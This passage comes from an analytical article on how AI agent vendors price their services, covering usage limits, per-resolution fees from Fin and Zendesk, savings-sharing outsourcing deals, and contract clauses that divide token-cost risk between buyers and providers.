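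Salesforce can also change how quickly customers use up the credits, because the rate card allows it to update the number of credits per action "from time to time". The card lists one charge as still to be announced, for outside software and agents that reach a customer's Salesforce data through a service called Headless 360. A company that plans to work this way can't yet tell how long its allowance will last.

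These editions combine a fee per user with metered charges, which may be why accounts differ on where Salesforce's pricing is heading. The Information lists Salesforce, along with Anthropic, ServiceNow and Workday, among the companies that have moved from flat fees towards charging by use.

### A coding subscription with changing limits

Providers that charge a flat fee can limit usage when a few subscribers use far more than the rest. Anthropic's monthly Claude subscriptions, which include its coding agent, Claude Code, already had a limit that reset every five hours. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits from 28 August, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some subscribers had been running Claude Code around the clock, and one on the $200-a-month plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens. Even $20,000 would equal 100 months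 of fees, although the tokens would have cost Anthropic less than their list price.

A usage limit that resets every five hours does little to stop someone from using the agent day and night. A weekly limit caps total use while still letting most people work intensively for an afternoon. Subscribers on the more expensive plans could buy extra use at list prices once they reached the limit.

Anthropic could make this change with a month's notice because people paid by the month. But if Salesforce has promised an AELA customer unlimited use for three years, it can't introduce a weekly limit in the second year unless the customer agrees or the contract already allows one.

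### When a flat fee can last

A flat fee is safest when use has a limit that doesn't depend on the contract. An employee who has to start each task can start only so many in a day, but an agent that answers customers or monitors a database can run all the time. This may be why Salesforce's flat plans for individual users cover agents that work for employees, while it generally charges for agents that serve customers through credits or by the conversation.

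The choice of model determines whether that natural limit is low enough. An action that takes four rounds, as in the earlier example, costs 11.2 cents in tokens on Gemini 4 Argon at current prices, so an employee would use up the $125 fee with about 1,100 actions a month, or 56 per working day. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the same action would cost at most about 0.6 cents, and the fee would cover roughly 20,000 actions a month, or two every minute of the working day. A provider can therefore offer unmetered use of a small model with little risk, as long as the model does the work well enough and tasks stay short.

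A large number of varied customers also helps. In the example with light and heavy users, each person has a one-in-ten chance of being a heavy user. With only 100 randomly chosen users, the provider has about a one-in-eight chance of getting at least 14 heavy users, enough that the $50 fee no longer covers its costs. With 10,000 users, the chance of such a loss is practically zero. This protection disappears if the flat fee mainly attracts heavy users, or if a new model makes everyone's tasks more expensive at once.

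A provider without these advantages needs profits from other products. Salesforce had $11.6 billion in revenue and an operating margin of 22.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). That is about $2.6 billion in operating profit. A hundred contracts that each lost $2.45 million over three years, as in scenario B with doubling tasks, would cost Salesforce about $20 million a quarter, less than 1% of that profit.

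A small company that sells only agents has no profits from other products to cover its losses. One contract of this kind would lose $2.15 million in its third year alone. If the company went out of business, the buyer would have to buy four million tasks a year elsewhere at the market price.

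## Charging for results

A buyer who pays a flat fee or a usage-based price usually pays even when the agent fails. An outcome-based price can be a set amount for each completed unit of work, such as a resolved customer query, or a share of the money that the agents save or earn. If the buyer pays per completed unit, the provider bears the cost of failed runs as well as changes in token prices and token use. If the buyer pays a share of the savings, the two companies also have to agree on how much the agents saved.

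### The lowest price that covers the failures

If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 700, the provider pays for 1,000 runs and gets paid for 700. To break even, it has to charge:

**lowest price per result = cost per run ÷ success rate**

This is the cost per successful task, and LangWatch's *Cost per successful task* gives the same formula. In the first year of the three-year example, a run costs $0.35, including $0.25 for tokens. The table shows how the lowest price changes as the agent and its costs change.

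| Situation | Calculation | Lowest price per result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of runs succeed | $0.35 ÷ 0.7 | $0.50 |
| 50% of runs succeed | $0.35 ÷ 0.5 | $0.70 |
| Token prices double, 70% succeed | $0.60 ÷ 0.7 | $0.86 |
| Failed runs cost twice as much as successful ones, 70% succeed | ($0.35 × 0.7 + $0.70 × 0.3) ÷ 0.7 | $0.65 |

The last case is realistic, since agents often use more tokens on problems they can't solve.

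To earn a 30% margin at 70% success, the provider would charge about $0.71 per result. That brings in $0.50 per attempt, the same as the fixed price in the three-year example. By the third year, the three scenarios look like this:

| Scenario, year 3 | Cost per run | Lowest price at 70% success | Success rate needed to break even at $0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Token prices halve each year, token use stays the same | $0.16 | $0.23 | 23% |
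| B. Token prices halve each year, tokens per task triple | $0.66 | $0.95 | 93% |
| C. Token prices double once, tokens per task rise 50% each year | $1.23 | $1.75 | Impossible |

In scenario C, the provider would lose money even if its agent never failed. A higher success rate can offset moderately higher token costs, but it can't exceed 100%.

The success rate also varies between buyers. Futurum's *Zendesk Bets on Autonomous AI Agents* reports that agents from Zendesk, a customer-service software company, resolved 47% of queries at the streaming service BritBox and 70% at a motor vehicle agency. If a run cost the provider $0.35 at both, each resolved query would cost it $0.74 at BritBox and $0.50 at the agency. A provider that charges every buyer the same price per result earns less on each result from buyers with harder queries, and may lose money on them.

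Models with a low price per attempt can be expensive by this measure. In a test of ten models by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI software, GPT-5 cost $0.32 per attempt and GPT-5.5 cost $0.42. But GPT-5 passed only 41% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.5, so it cost 21% more per success. In a note on 1 November 2026, Gartner advised companies to compare models on cost per successful task. It warned that comparing cost per token "ignores the key cost drivers of token consumption and success rates", according to Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026).

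### Fin's price of 99 cents

The best-known price per result is Fin's $0.99 per resolved query. The company behind it, Intercom, took the name of its agent in May 2026. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, lists what it charges for:

| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that Fin's answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 |
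| Fin completes a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handoff to staff | $0.99 |
| Fin finds that a sales prospect doesn't meet the buyer's criteria | $0.99 |
| Fin finds that a prospect does meet them and passes the prospect on | $9.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin notices frustration and hands over | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |

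Fin charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks. Buyers that use Fin with another company's help desk pay $49 a month for 50 resolutions and $0.99 for each additional one. Unused resolutions expire, so a buyer with only five in a month pays $9.80 for each.

A resolution is therefore an answer followed by thanks or silence. On other companies' help desks, Fin counts a query as resolved once the customer has been silent for 24 hours. This includes queries from frustrated customers who leave, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

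If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. But a customer who starts a new conversation about the same problem could trigger a second charge, and the buyer would then pay $1.98 to solve one problem.

The price of a handoff can depend on where the buyer wrote the instruction for it. Fin charges nothing when it follows a general rule that sends certain customers to staff, but $0.99 when the same instruction is in a procedure. An employee has to finish the work in both cases. A buyer with many such handoffs could save money by checking where it has written its instructions.

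### How Fin's margin changed

Fin lost money on each resolution at first. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, chief executive Eoghan McCabe said he was told at launch that each resolution would cost the company $1.21. It charged $0.99 anyway because it liked the price.

Tommy Bettles, a finance executive at Fin, told the billing company Chargebee that the product's resolution rate had risen from the 30s at launch to the high 60s. The rate matters because Fin pays for every conversation, including those it doesn't resolve. Aisling O'Reilly, its head of pricing, said the company had "taken on all of the LLM cost risk", meaning the risk that language models become more expensive to run.

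These figures allow a rough estimate of how the higher resolution rate affected profit. If the rate at launch was 35%, a cost of $1.21 per resolution equals 42 cents per conversation. At that cost per conversation, a rate of 68% would reduce the cost per resolution to about 62 cents. The higher rate alone would have turned a loss of 22 cents per resolution into a profit of 37 cents, a margin of about 37%.

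McCabe said Fin later reached "software-level gross margins" but gave no figure. Software companies often have gross margins of around 75%. If Fin's were similar, each resolution would cost the company about 25 cents, and the cost per conversation must also have fallen by roughly 60%. Bettles credits falling model costs, better choice of models and Fin's own model, Apex, along with the higher resolution rate. Fergal Reid, who leads the company's AI group, said tokens had become much cheaper but Fin was using more of them to answer harder questions.

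Gartner forecasts a fivefold rise in costs for agentic workflows in general. With that increase, a resolution that costs Fin 25 cents would cost about $1.24, and Fin would lose money again. Gartner also predicted in January that by 2030 generative AI would cost more per resolution than offshore human agents. If so, a provider couldn't simply pass on its costs, because the buyer could go back to using people.

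McCabe sees a lot of room to raise Fin's prices while keeping them below the cost of human staff. A resolution by Intercom's own staff cost $26, including salaries, offices and benefits, and some other companies claim costs as low as $5. He expects Fin to eventually charge more for queries that save an employee an hour or longer, and mentioned possible prices from $1.99 to $4.99. Separate prices for harder work would also protect Fin from buyers whose queries use far more tokens than average.

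### What other companies count as resolved

Zendesk changed its definition of a resolution on 18 May 2026. According to Robylon (2026), a rival vendor, Zendesk now charges only for a "verified resolution", in which a second language model reviews the conversation and confirms the outcome. It charges nothing if a person had to finish the job, or if the agent handled the query but Zendesk couldn't verify the result. Díaz (2026) reports in *Zendesk AI Review (2026)* that this review takes place at the end of a 72-hour window and that the model has to decide whether the customer was satisfied.

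Fin therefore charges when a customer goes silent, while Zendesk charges only if its reviewer also accepts the resolution. The stricter definition costs more, since Nexithon Technologies lists Zendesk's price at $1.50 per resolution for buyers that commit in advance. Suppose 1,000 customers get an answer and ask for nothing more. Fin would charge $990. If Zendesk's reviewer accepted 800 of the resolutions, Zendesk would charge $1,200, while Fin's bill would work out at about $1.24 for each of those 800. Zendesk would be cheaper only if its reviewer rejected more than a third of the 1,000. A buyer can therefore do better with a loose definition at a low price, provided it checks how many of the resolutions are real.

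Zendesk supplies both the agent and the model that evaluates it, so the review is not independent. A language model also can't determine from a transcript whether the customer's refund arrived. Díaz points out that the automation rate on Zendesk's dashboard rose after the change because its definition had changed too. A buyer that had tied a bonus or a price to that rate would have seen it rise without any improvement in the service.

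Other companies define a billable result differently. *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, by another rival vendor, My AskAI, notes that the agent company Sierra counts results that customers confirm, and that Fin began to include handoffs when it renamed its unit from "resolution" to "outcome" in late 2025. HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolution, about half of Fin's price. Zendesk acknowledges that definitions "vary wildly". Futurum reports that Zendesk's engineers agree with each larger customer on what counts as a success. This makes the price fit the work better but harder to compare with other vendors' prices.

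### A share of the savings

Outsourcing clients are pushing for lower prices, and their contracts more often tie payment to an improvement in the client's business than to the completion of a single task. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues describe several examples.

TCS's chief executive said that about 80% of its contracts for finance, human resources and other business services now use outcome performance measures. Someone with knowledge of the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. The figure covers only one segment of TCS, and a contract can include such a measure without making the whole fee depend on it, for example by adding what might be a small bonus for processing invoices on time.

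Cognizant and Daimler Truck signed a contract in February 2026 under which they split the cost savings from AI, according to people familiar with the terms. Such a fee follows a simple formula:

**fee = provider's share × (old cost − new cost)**

The old cost is known as the baseline. If work that used to cost $10 million a year now costs $7 million, a provider entitled to half the savings receives $1.5 million. If the client successfully argues that the work would have cost only $9.5 million without AI, the baseline falls by 5%, but the fee falls by 17%, to $1.25 million. After three years, nobody can observe what the old way of working would have cost, so the baseline is easy to dispute.

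McKinsey figures cited by Nexithon Technologies show how widely savings can vary. Opening a bank account for a new customer cost $50 to $150 before agents and can cost $10 to $30 with them. That saves $20 to $140 per customer, so a provider paid half the saving would receive $10 to $70. An agent that handles 2,500 such customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000 to run, or $4 to $6 per customer. If tokens make up about a quarter of that, as McKinsey estimates for a customer-service agent in banking, doubling their price would add at most $1.50 per customer. In work like this, the baseline is a bigger risk to the provider than token prices.

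Who pays for the tokens still affects how the client and provider share an increase in token costs. If the client pays and counts the tokens as part of the new cost, an extra $200,000 of tokens lowers the saving by $200,000 and the provider's half share by $100,000, so the two companies split the increase equally. If the provider pays and the formula leaves the tokens out, the provider bears the full $200,000.

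HCLTech took on more risk in a cloud management contract with the German energy company E.ON in June 2025. Two people familiar with the contract told Reuters that HCLTech would receive nothing in the first year, and that payments from the second year would depend on efficiency gains and specific business results. Reuters didn't give the contract's length. If it ran for five years and HCLTech had the same costs each year, the company would have to collect 25% more than its yearly cost in each of the remaining four years to break even. For a three-year contract, it would need 50% more. HCLTech would also have spent the money long before it knew whether it would achieve the results.

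Salesforce's public prices are for users, conversations and actions, so a customer that wants to pay by result has to negotiate. The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* describes software companies starting to charge according to whether AI helps the customer's business, and gives Salesforce as an example of how complicated this change can be. Salesforce will gain a public price per result if it completes its purchase of Fin. It agreed in June to pay about $3.6 billion for the company and expected the deal to close between November 2026 and January 2027 (Salesforce, 2026). A buyer signing a long contract with Fin now should check whether the $0.99 price and the definition of a resolution will stay the same under Salesforce.

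### If the model developer charged for results

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in September 2026 that she would like to stop counting tokens and have business customers pay only for completed work, Roytburg reports. She didn't announce a price.

OpenAI could bear the risk of changing token costs more easily than most agent providers, because it sets its own token prices and knows what a token costs to produce. A provider has to pay whatever its supplier charges. If OpenAI sold completed work to agent providers, they could offer a fixed price per result without risking a loss if token prices rose.

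But OpenAI would probably want to run the whole agent itself before it promised to charge nothing for failures. The same model can use several times as many tokens in one harness as in another, and a failure may come from the agent provider's software or the buyer's poor instructions. If OpenAI ran the whole agent, it would compete with the agent providers that buy its tokens.

### What the fee encourages

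McCabe mainly argues that charging by result gives Fin a reason to improve. If the company charged for every conversation, it would earn the same however many it resolved. According to GTMnow, Fin resolves a million issues a week. At a resolution rate of 67%, one more percentage point would add about 15,000 resolutions a week, worth roughly $770,000 a year. Much of that would be profit, because Fin already pays to handle those conversations.

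The incentive is weaker when a better agent costs more to run. In Arize's test, the open model gpt-oss-120b passed only 33% of the time but cost just $0.054 per success, or about two cents per attempt. Suppose a customer-service provider faced the same choice at a fee of $0.99, and the buyer's staff handled every failure for $5:

| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Provider's profit per query | Buyer's cost per query |
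|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33% | $0.02 | $0.31 | $3.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | $0.42 | $0.24 | $2.31 |

The provider earns more with the worse model, even though the better one would save the buyer $1.37 per query. The provider would prefer GPT-5.5 only if the fee exceeded about $1.20. At a fee of $1.30, the buyer's cost with GPT-5.5 would be $2.52, so the buyer could save money by agreeing to a higher fee. If the provider could detect failures, it could also try the cheap model first and send only the failed queries to GPT-5.5.

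The same problem affects whether a provider has its agent attempt a query. At a fee of $0.71 for a success and a cost of $0.35 per run, an attempt is worthwhile for the provider only if the agent has at least a 49% chance of success. For a buyer whose staff would otherwise do the job at a cost of $5, spending $0.35 is worthwhile at a 7% chance. A provider that can recognise difficult queries therefore has a reason to hand them to the buyer's staff too soon. Competition limits this if buyers compare resolution rates, and so does a penalty for a low rate. GTMnow reports that Fin offers a guarantee of up to $1 million if it misses its resolution targets.

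Charging by result also gives the provider a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. Fin's rival Ada has criticised vendors that treat a customer's silence as success. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* accepts that the concern is legitimate and claims that Fin counts only resolutions in which the customer's issue "was confirmed solved". That is hard to reconcile with Fin's price documentation, which includes resolutions that Fin only assumes. A provider could also earn more by making it difficult to reach a person, since a customer who gives up looks the same as one who is satisfied.

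### Did the agent cause the result?

Many queries would have been resolved without an agent, some of them by customers who would have found the answer on a good help page. Suppose Fin resolves 1,000 queries for $990, but 400 of those customers would have managed without it. The buyer has paid $1.65 for each of the 600 extra resolutions. The invoice is still correct, because Fin's pricing isn't limited to extra resolutions, but the higher price per extra resolution affects whether the agent is worth buying.

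A holdout group can measure the difference. The buyer sends a random sample of customers through the old process and compares them with the customers the agent serves. Suppose the buyer has 10,000 queries and holds back 1,000. If 60% of customers in the holdout group and 66% in the agent's group don't contact the company again within a week, the measured gain is six points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 9.2 points. A fee based on six points would be more than twice what it should be if the true gain is at the low end of that range, and about a third too low if it is at the high end. With 100,000 queries and 10,000 held back, the interval narrows to between 5 and 7 points.

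Holdout groups therefore suit large buyers with many similar tasks. They are hard to use in a contract like E.ON's, where the provider manages one company's cloud systems and there may be no comparable group to hold back. They also cost the buyer money, because it gives up the agent's savings on the queries it holds back and must keep the old process running during the comparison.

Results can also depend on events that neither company expected. If a delivery firm goes on strike, a retailer may get more complaints, and an agent that can't trace the missing parcels will resolve a smaller share of queries. In a savings contract, the client may delay the changes to its own systems that the savings require, while the provider still has to pay for its tokens.

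The usual response is to define the result more narrowly, so that it covers only what the agent controls. Fin, for example, charges for a completed procedure that ends in a handoff. If it collects the customer's details, checks the order and passes the case to an employee, the fee applies even if the employee takes a week to issue the refund. This is fairer to the vendor, but a narrower definition brings the fee closer to a charge per action, and the buyer again pays for work that may not solve the customer's problem.

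### Checking the bill

Buyers can correct for a generous definition of a resolution by auditing what they were charged for. According to Sher, Fin lets them open every conversation it has billed. A buyer with 10,000 resolutions a month could read a random 200. If 24 of those customers clearly hadn't received the help they needed, about 12% of the bill, or $1,188 a month, would be for failures, though the true share would probably lie between 7% and 17%. Reading the conversations would take ten hours at three minutes each, which a large buyer could easily justify but a small one might not.

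A buyer can find bad answers by reading transcripts, but not answers that looked right and failed to solve the customer's problem. To find those, the buyer has to ask customers or check whether they contacted the company again by any route, including phone. Fin itself suggests that a buyer ask what triggers a charge, how the vendor checks quality and whether the buyer can inspect the conversations.

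Testing an agent before the contract begins costs less than a dispute afterwards. If a provider runs its agent on 400 of the buyer's past queries and succeeds at 280, the true success rate is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. At $0.35 per run, that puts the break-even price between 47 and 53 cents per successful query. The test costs $140 plus the time needed to check the results. It is a poor guide to the third year of a contract, when both the queries and the models will have changed.

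### Risk and incentives

A provider that isn't confident about its success rate will ask for a higher price to cover the risk. The buyer then has to decide how much the provider's incentive to succeed is worth. A large provider can spread the risk over many customers and may charge little extra, while a small one may have to charge more or turn the work down.

The buyer and provider can also divide the fee into a charge per attempt and a charge per success. In the first year of the example, the buyer might pay $0.25 per attempt plus about $0.36 per success, or $0.50 per task at a success rate of 70%. If the rate falls to 50%, the provider's margin drops from 15 cents to about 8 cents per task. It would drop to less than one cent if the provider charged only for successes, at $0.71 each. Compared with that arrangement, the divided fee halves both the provider's loss when the success rate falls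 and its gain when the rate rises.

Neither version protects the provider from rising token prices, since both fees stay fixed. Charging by result makes sense when the provider can raise the success rate, and Fin's history suggests that it can raise it a lot. But the provider has no such influence over what OpenAI or Google will charge in two years.

### How common these prices are

Prices that depend entirely on results are still rare in software, though the evidence comes from two small samples. Gupta found only one among the 29 product lines with public prices. According to Deerfield Green, Bain examined more than 30 software vendors and found none that had moved fully to outcome-based pricing. About 65% had introduced a mix of pricing methods, and the other 35% had raised their price per user and included AI features.

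Gartner's *Strategic Agentic AI Pricing for Product Leaders* forecasts a much higher figure, that 55% of AI offerings "will link pricing to outcomes", though outcomes could determine only a small part of the price. McCabe also said that customers surveyed by Fin didn't want to pay per conversation instead, but he didn't say how many were asked. Those customers had also already chosen to buy from a company that charges by result.

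Outsourcing companies report higher shares in some parts of their business. In *Indian IT Companies Embrace Outcome-Based Pricing Amid AI Revolution*, Malik (2026) reports that 45% of the business-process outsourcing contracts Cognizant signed were outcome-based, while Infosys hadn't seen a significant increase. Such contracts still bring in a small part of the Indian industry's revenue. Malik's definition includes payment for "actual usage" as well as for results, so some of these contracts may charge for each transaction regardless of the result.

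Malik adds that the approach works particularly well for small, short AI projects with measurable results. Short projects also suit the provider because it can set a new price before its token costs change much. In a three-year contract with a fixed price per result, the provider can't do this unless the contract allows the price to change.

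## Contract clauses that divide the risk

A provider and a buyer signing a three-year contract can agree in advance on when and how the price will change. Some possible clauses protect only one of them. Others cover the price of a token but not the number of tokens a task takes.

### Why frequent changes favour flexible terms

*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), a theoretical paper by the economists Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, explains the basic trade-off using building work as its main example. Under a fixed price, the builder keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to keep costs down. But if the plans change, the two sides lose time and money renegotiating. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the builder's costs plus a fee. The builder then has little reason to save, but changes are easier because the buyer covers their cost. The paper concludes that a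 fixed price suits simple projects that the buyer can specify fully in advance, while cost-plus suits complex ones that are likely to change.

Suppose a fixed price leads the provider in the three-year example to save 5 cents per task, or $50,000 a year on a million tasks. If each renegotiation costs the two companies $20,000 in staff time and legal fees, three in a year would cost $60,000, more than the fixed price saves. Three renegotiations a year are plausible when developers release new models every few months.

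The theory is mostly about changes in what the buyer needs, but token prices can change while the work stays the same. Because these prices are published, the two companies can agree on a formula and avoid arguing each time they change. The provider controls part of its costs, since it chooses the harness and the effort setting, but it does not control what Google charges. This is a reason for the provider to bear the costs it can influence and for both companies to share the rest.

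| Clause | What triggers it | Who gains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | Each token bill | Provider if costs rise, buyer if they fall | Provider has little reason to save tokens |
| Index-linked price | A change in a published index | Provider if the index rises, buyer if it falls | Index doesn't match the provider's costs |
| Cap and floor | A formula price outside the limits | Buyer from the cap, provider from the floor | A very large change still causes a loss |
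| Scheduled price review | A date in the contract | Whoever has more bargaining power | The two sides can't agree |
| Comparison with market prices | Buyer's request | Buyer | No rival sells quite the same service |
| Limit on changing credit rates | A new rate card | Buyer | Provider adds new kinds of charge |
| Right to substitute models | A cheaper model | Provider, or both if they share the saving | Quality falls and nobody notices |
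| Rules for withdrawn models | Developer's retirement notice | Both | The replacement costs more |
| Rollover of unused commitments | Buyer uses less than it paid for | Buyer | Delayed work costs the provider more |
| Short term with a renewal option | End of the term | Whoever holds the option | Holder renews only when the other side loses |

### Pass-through with a token limit

Under a plain pass-through, the buyer pays for both higher token prices and higher token use. A cap on the tokens billed per task would leave the risk of higher use with the provider. Suppose a task in the first year takes 250,000 tokens at an average of $1 per million, and the contract sets the cap at that number. The buyer pays $0.25 for the tokens plus the usual fee of $0.25. If the token price doubles, the buyer pays $0.75 a task. If the agent starts using 375,000 tokens, the provider pays for the extra 125,000.

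This arrangement can hurt the provider more than a fixed price would. In the third year of scenario B, tokens cost a quarter of what they did at the start, but each task takes nine times as many. The buyer would pay about 31 cents for a task that costs the provider 66 cents, so the provider would lose about 35 cents a task, compared with 16 cents under the fixed price of $0.50. The loss is larger because the provider passes on all the savings from cheaper tokens within the limit and still pays for every token above it. Raising the limit each year by an agreed percentage would reduce the problem.

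In *Rethinking managed services in the age of AI*, the IT services company CGI recommends combining a fixed base fee, a variable charge for AI consumption and a bonus for measurable results. CGI sells such services, and the variable charge would protect its own margin. It also warns that pricing designed to reflect every kind of value can become too complex to manage or to compare with other offers.

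### A price that follows an index

An index-linked price avoids the need to inspect the provider's token bill. In the three-year example, tokens make up half of the starting price, so half of the price could move with an index:

**price per task = $0.50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × index ratio)**

The index ratio is the current value of the index divided by its value when the contract began. The contract also keeps the price within 20% of $0.50, which gives a floor of $0.40 and a cap of $0.60. The table assumes that the provider's own token price moves exactly with the index, and uses the fall in Ramp's index between March and September 2026.

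| Change since the start | Formula price | Price within limits | Provider's cost | Margin per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.500 | $0.50 | $0.350 | $0.150 |
| Index falls from $1.15 to $0.68 | $0.398 | $0.40 | $0.248 | $0.152 |
| Index doubles | $0.750 | $0.60 | $0.600 | None |
| Index falls from $1.15 to $0.68, tokens per task rise 50% | $0.398 | $0.40 | $0.322 | $0.078 |

The formula works well in the second row, where the buyer saves 10 cents and the provider keeps its margin. In the third row, the cap leaves the provider with no profit, but at a fixed price of $0.50 it would have lost 10 cents a task.

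The last row shows the flaw. The index has fallen by 41%, but the agent uses half as many tokens again, so the token cost of a task falls by only 11%:

**0.59 × 1.5 = 0.89**

The buyer pays 10 cents less for a task that costs the provider only about 3 cents less. Over three years, an index like this can leave the provider worse off than no index at all:

| Scenario | Fixed price | Index with limits | Index without limits |
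|---|---|---|---|
| A. Token prices halve each year, token use stays the same | $762,500 | $562,500 | $450,000 |
| B. Token prices halve each year, tokens per task triple | $12,500 | −$187,500 | −$300,000 |
| C. Token prices double once, tokens per task rise 50% each year | −$925,000 | −$725,000 | −$425,000 |

In scenario B, the provider must cut its price while its costs rise. In scenario C, the index covers only about half of the loss, even without a cap.

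The limits take effect once the index has moved by 40% in either direction. Ramp's index and Silicon Data's both moved by more than that in 2026, so the price under such a contract could easily stay at the cap or the floor for much of the term. US federal purchasing rules have long allowed a fixed price with an "economic price adjustment" that follows published prices, an index, or the contractor's actual labour or material costs. The standard clauses have set a tighter cap, limiting total increases to 10% of the original unit price, which would stop the price in this example at $0.55.

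### Choosing the index

The average price customers pay per token can fall even when no individual price changes. Suppose half of all tokens cost $1.50 per million and half cost $0.30, for an average of $0.90. If customers cut the expensive share to a quarter, the average drops to $0.60. A provider that still needs the expensive model pays the same as before, but the formula cuts the price it charges from 50 cents to about 42 and its margin by more than half.

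Ramp's index reflects such shifts. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were setting defaults to steer employees away from frontier models. Prices also fell faster at OpenAI than at Anthropic. A provider that used only Claude but had tied its contract to the combined index would therefore have had to lower its price partly because OpenAI's customers were paying less.

Separate indexes would solve that part of the problem. *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, published in the newsletter theinnermostloop, announced daily indexes for Anthropic and OpenAI from the data company Ornn. The newsletter's writer helped form Ornn and advises it. Each index is the total dollars customers paid divided by the total tokens they bought, so it still falls when customers move to a developer's smaller models.

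A contract could instead name two or three models and calculate the cost of a fixed mix of input, cached input and output tokens at their list prices. Customers' choices wouldn't affect this measure, but the two companies would have to agree on a replacement when a developer withdrew one of the models. They could also average the index over three months, so that the price for a whole year doesn't depend on the index's value on one day.

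### Linking the price to test tasks

A measure based on whole tasks would reflect both the token price and the number of tokens used. At the start of the contract, the buyer and provider could choose 200 tasks typical of the buyer's work. Every quarter the provider would run its agent on them, and the formula would use the change in the token bill per successful task. In the case where the index fell 41% and token use rose 50%, that bill would fall 11%, the price would fall to about 47 cents, and the provider would keep its 15-cent margin.

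At 25 cents per task, the tokens for 200 tasks would cost $50, though checking the results would cost more. The measurement could be fairly precise because the tasks stay the same. If the cost of repeated runs varies by about 30% of the mean, as Smékal found for coding problems, the standard error is about 2% for the average cost of 200 tasks and about 3% for the change between two quarters.

The provider's own choices affect how many tokens its agent uses, so if its price rises whenever the agent uses more, it has as little reason to save tokens as under a pass-through. The two companies could run the tasks in a standard harness that neither sells, but the result might then be a poor guide to what the provider's agent costs. They could also adjust the price for only part of the change. If the bill rises by 20% and the formula counts half of that, the provider still pays for some of the increase.

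Somebody also has to maintain the tasks. The provider has the agent and the token records, and the buyer can judge the results, but the provider benefits from a higher bill and the buyer from a lower one. An independent auditor could maintain the tasks, watch the runs and keep some of the tasks secret so that the provider can't tune its agent to them. An auditor might be worth paying for in a contract of $500,000 a year, but probably not in one of $20,000.

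A published benchmark would be cheaper, but its results can change a lot when the publisher revises the tests, as Artificial Analysis did in September. The contract would therefore have to specify the version and what happens when the publisher retires it. A benchmark of general office work may also be a poor measure of how well the service handles one buyer's insurance claims.

### Price reviews and market comparisons

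A scheduled review requires the two companies to discuss the price on a set date. The longer the gap between reviews, the more a sudden change can cost. If token prices double just after a yearly review, the provider in the example pays an extra 25 cents a task for almost a year, which adds up to about $250,000. With quarterly reviews, it would pay at most about $62,500 extra before it could ask for a higher price.

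CGI suggests "periodic recalibration points" and ranges within which the scope of the work can change. But if the old price stays in force when the two sides can't agree on a new one, the side that benefits from it can refuse to change it. A pricing formula that applies if talks fail, or a right to leave the contract, gives both sides a reason to settle. The provider should also show how its costs are changing, because in scenario B the contract still looks profitable after two years.

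A market comparison, called benchmarking in outsourcing contracts, lets the buyer have its price compared with what other providers charge. In the third year of scenario A, a rival would do the work for about 23 cents, so a comparison could bring the price down from 50 cents. In scenario C, the buyer has no reason to ask for one. A provider that accepts this clause therefore gives up its profit in good years and needs something in return to cover the bad ones.

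Prices are also hard to compare because providers define a resolution, an action or a credit differently. A buyer can make this easier by asking competing providers to quote for the same sample of tasks at the same minimum success rate.

The research firm IDC advises buyers of outsourced IT to start their own audit 90 to 120 days before a contract expires. It recommends clauses that give the buyer the right to audit, tie the bill to verified use and let the buyer reduce the scope. It also suggests asking how the provider will share savings from AI. In one example, a financial company's audit turned up 50 virtual machines that nobody had switched on for over three months, along with 15 terabytes of unused storage. The provider was still charging for all of it, and removing it saved €48,000 a year.

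### Credits that keep their value

A buyer can ask the provider to freeze the number of credits per action for the whole term. But if token prices double, the provider has to absorb the increase, as it would under any other fixed price. As a compromise, the contract could let the provider change the rate only when the model's list price changes, and only the part of the rate that covers tokens. If tokens account for half of a 50-credit task and their price rises by 20%, the task would go up to 55 credits.

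The provider could still introduce a new kind of action at a higher rate or start counting retries separately. Info-Tech Research Group recommends agreeing on fixed definitions of billable events, what moves the buyer to a higher tier, and how to dispute a bill. It also advises buyers to model normal and worst-case use before they sign. It offers its sample contract language only to paying members.

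Capping the price of an example task may be simpler. The contract could state that a typical refund request, described in an appendix, costs no more than 50 credits. The provider could then reorganise its rate card as it liked, as long as the refund request stayed within the limit.

### Changing models during the contract

The right to substitute models lets a provider benefit from falling prices. Without it, a contract signed for Claude Fable 5 would have kept the provider on that model after a cheaper version came out. The buyer may worry that the provider will switch to a worse model, so the clause needs a test that the new model must pass.

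Small drops in quality are hard to detect. Suppose the old model succeeds on 70% of tasks and the buyer wants to rule out a drop of more than two points. If the provider tests each model on a separate random sample, it needs about 4,000 tasks per model to reduce the margin of error on the difference to two points. At 35 cents a run, those 8,000 runs cost about $2,800, plus the cost of checking the results. With 400 tasks per model, the margin is more than six points, so a noticeably worse model could pass. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

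If the provider keeps the whole saving, it has a strong reason to look for cheaper models, but the buyer has an equally strong one to refuse every switch. Splitting the saving gives both a reason to agree. If a new model cut token costs from 25 cents to 15 cents and saved $100,000 a year, each side would get $50,000.

A three-year contract that names a single model will probably outlast it, so some model changes are unavoidable. The contract should state how soon the provider must tell the buyer about a change, who pays for testing the replacement, and what happens if the replacement costs more. For example, the provider could absorb an increase of up to 10% in the token cost per task and split anything above that with the buyer, and the contract could include a right to leave if the increase passes 50%.

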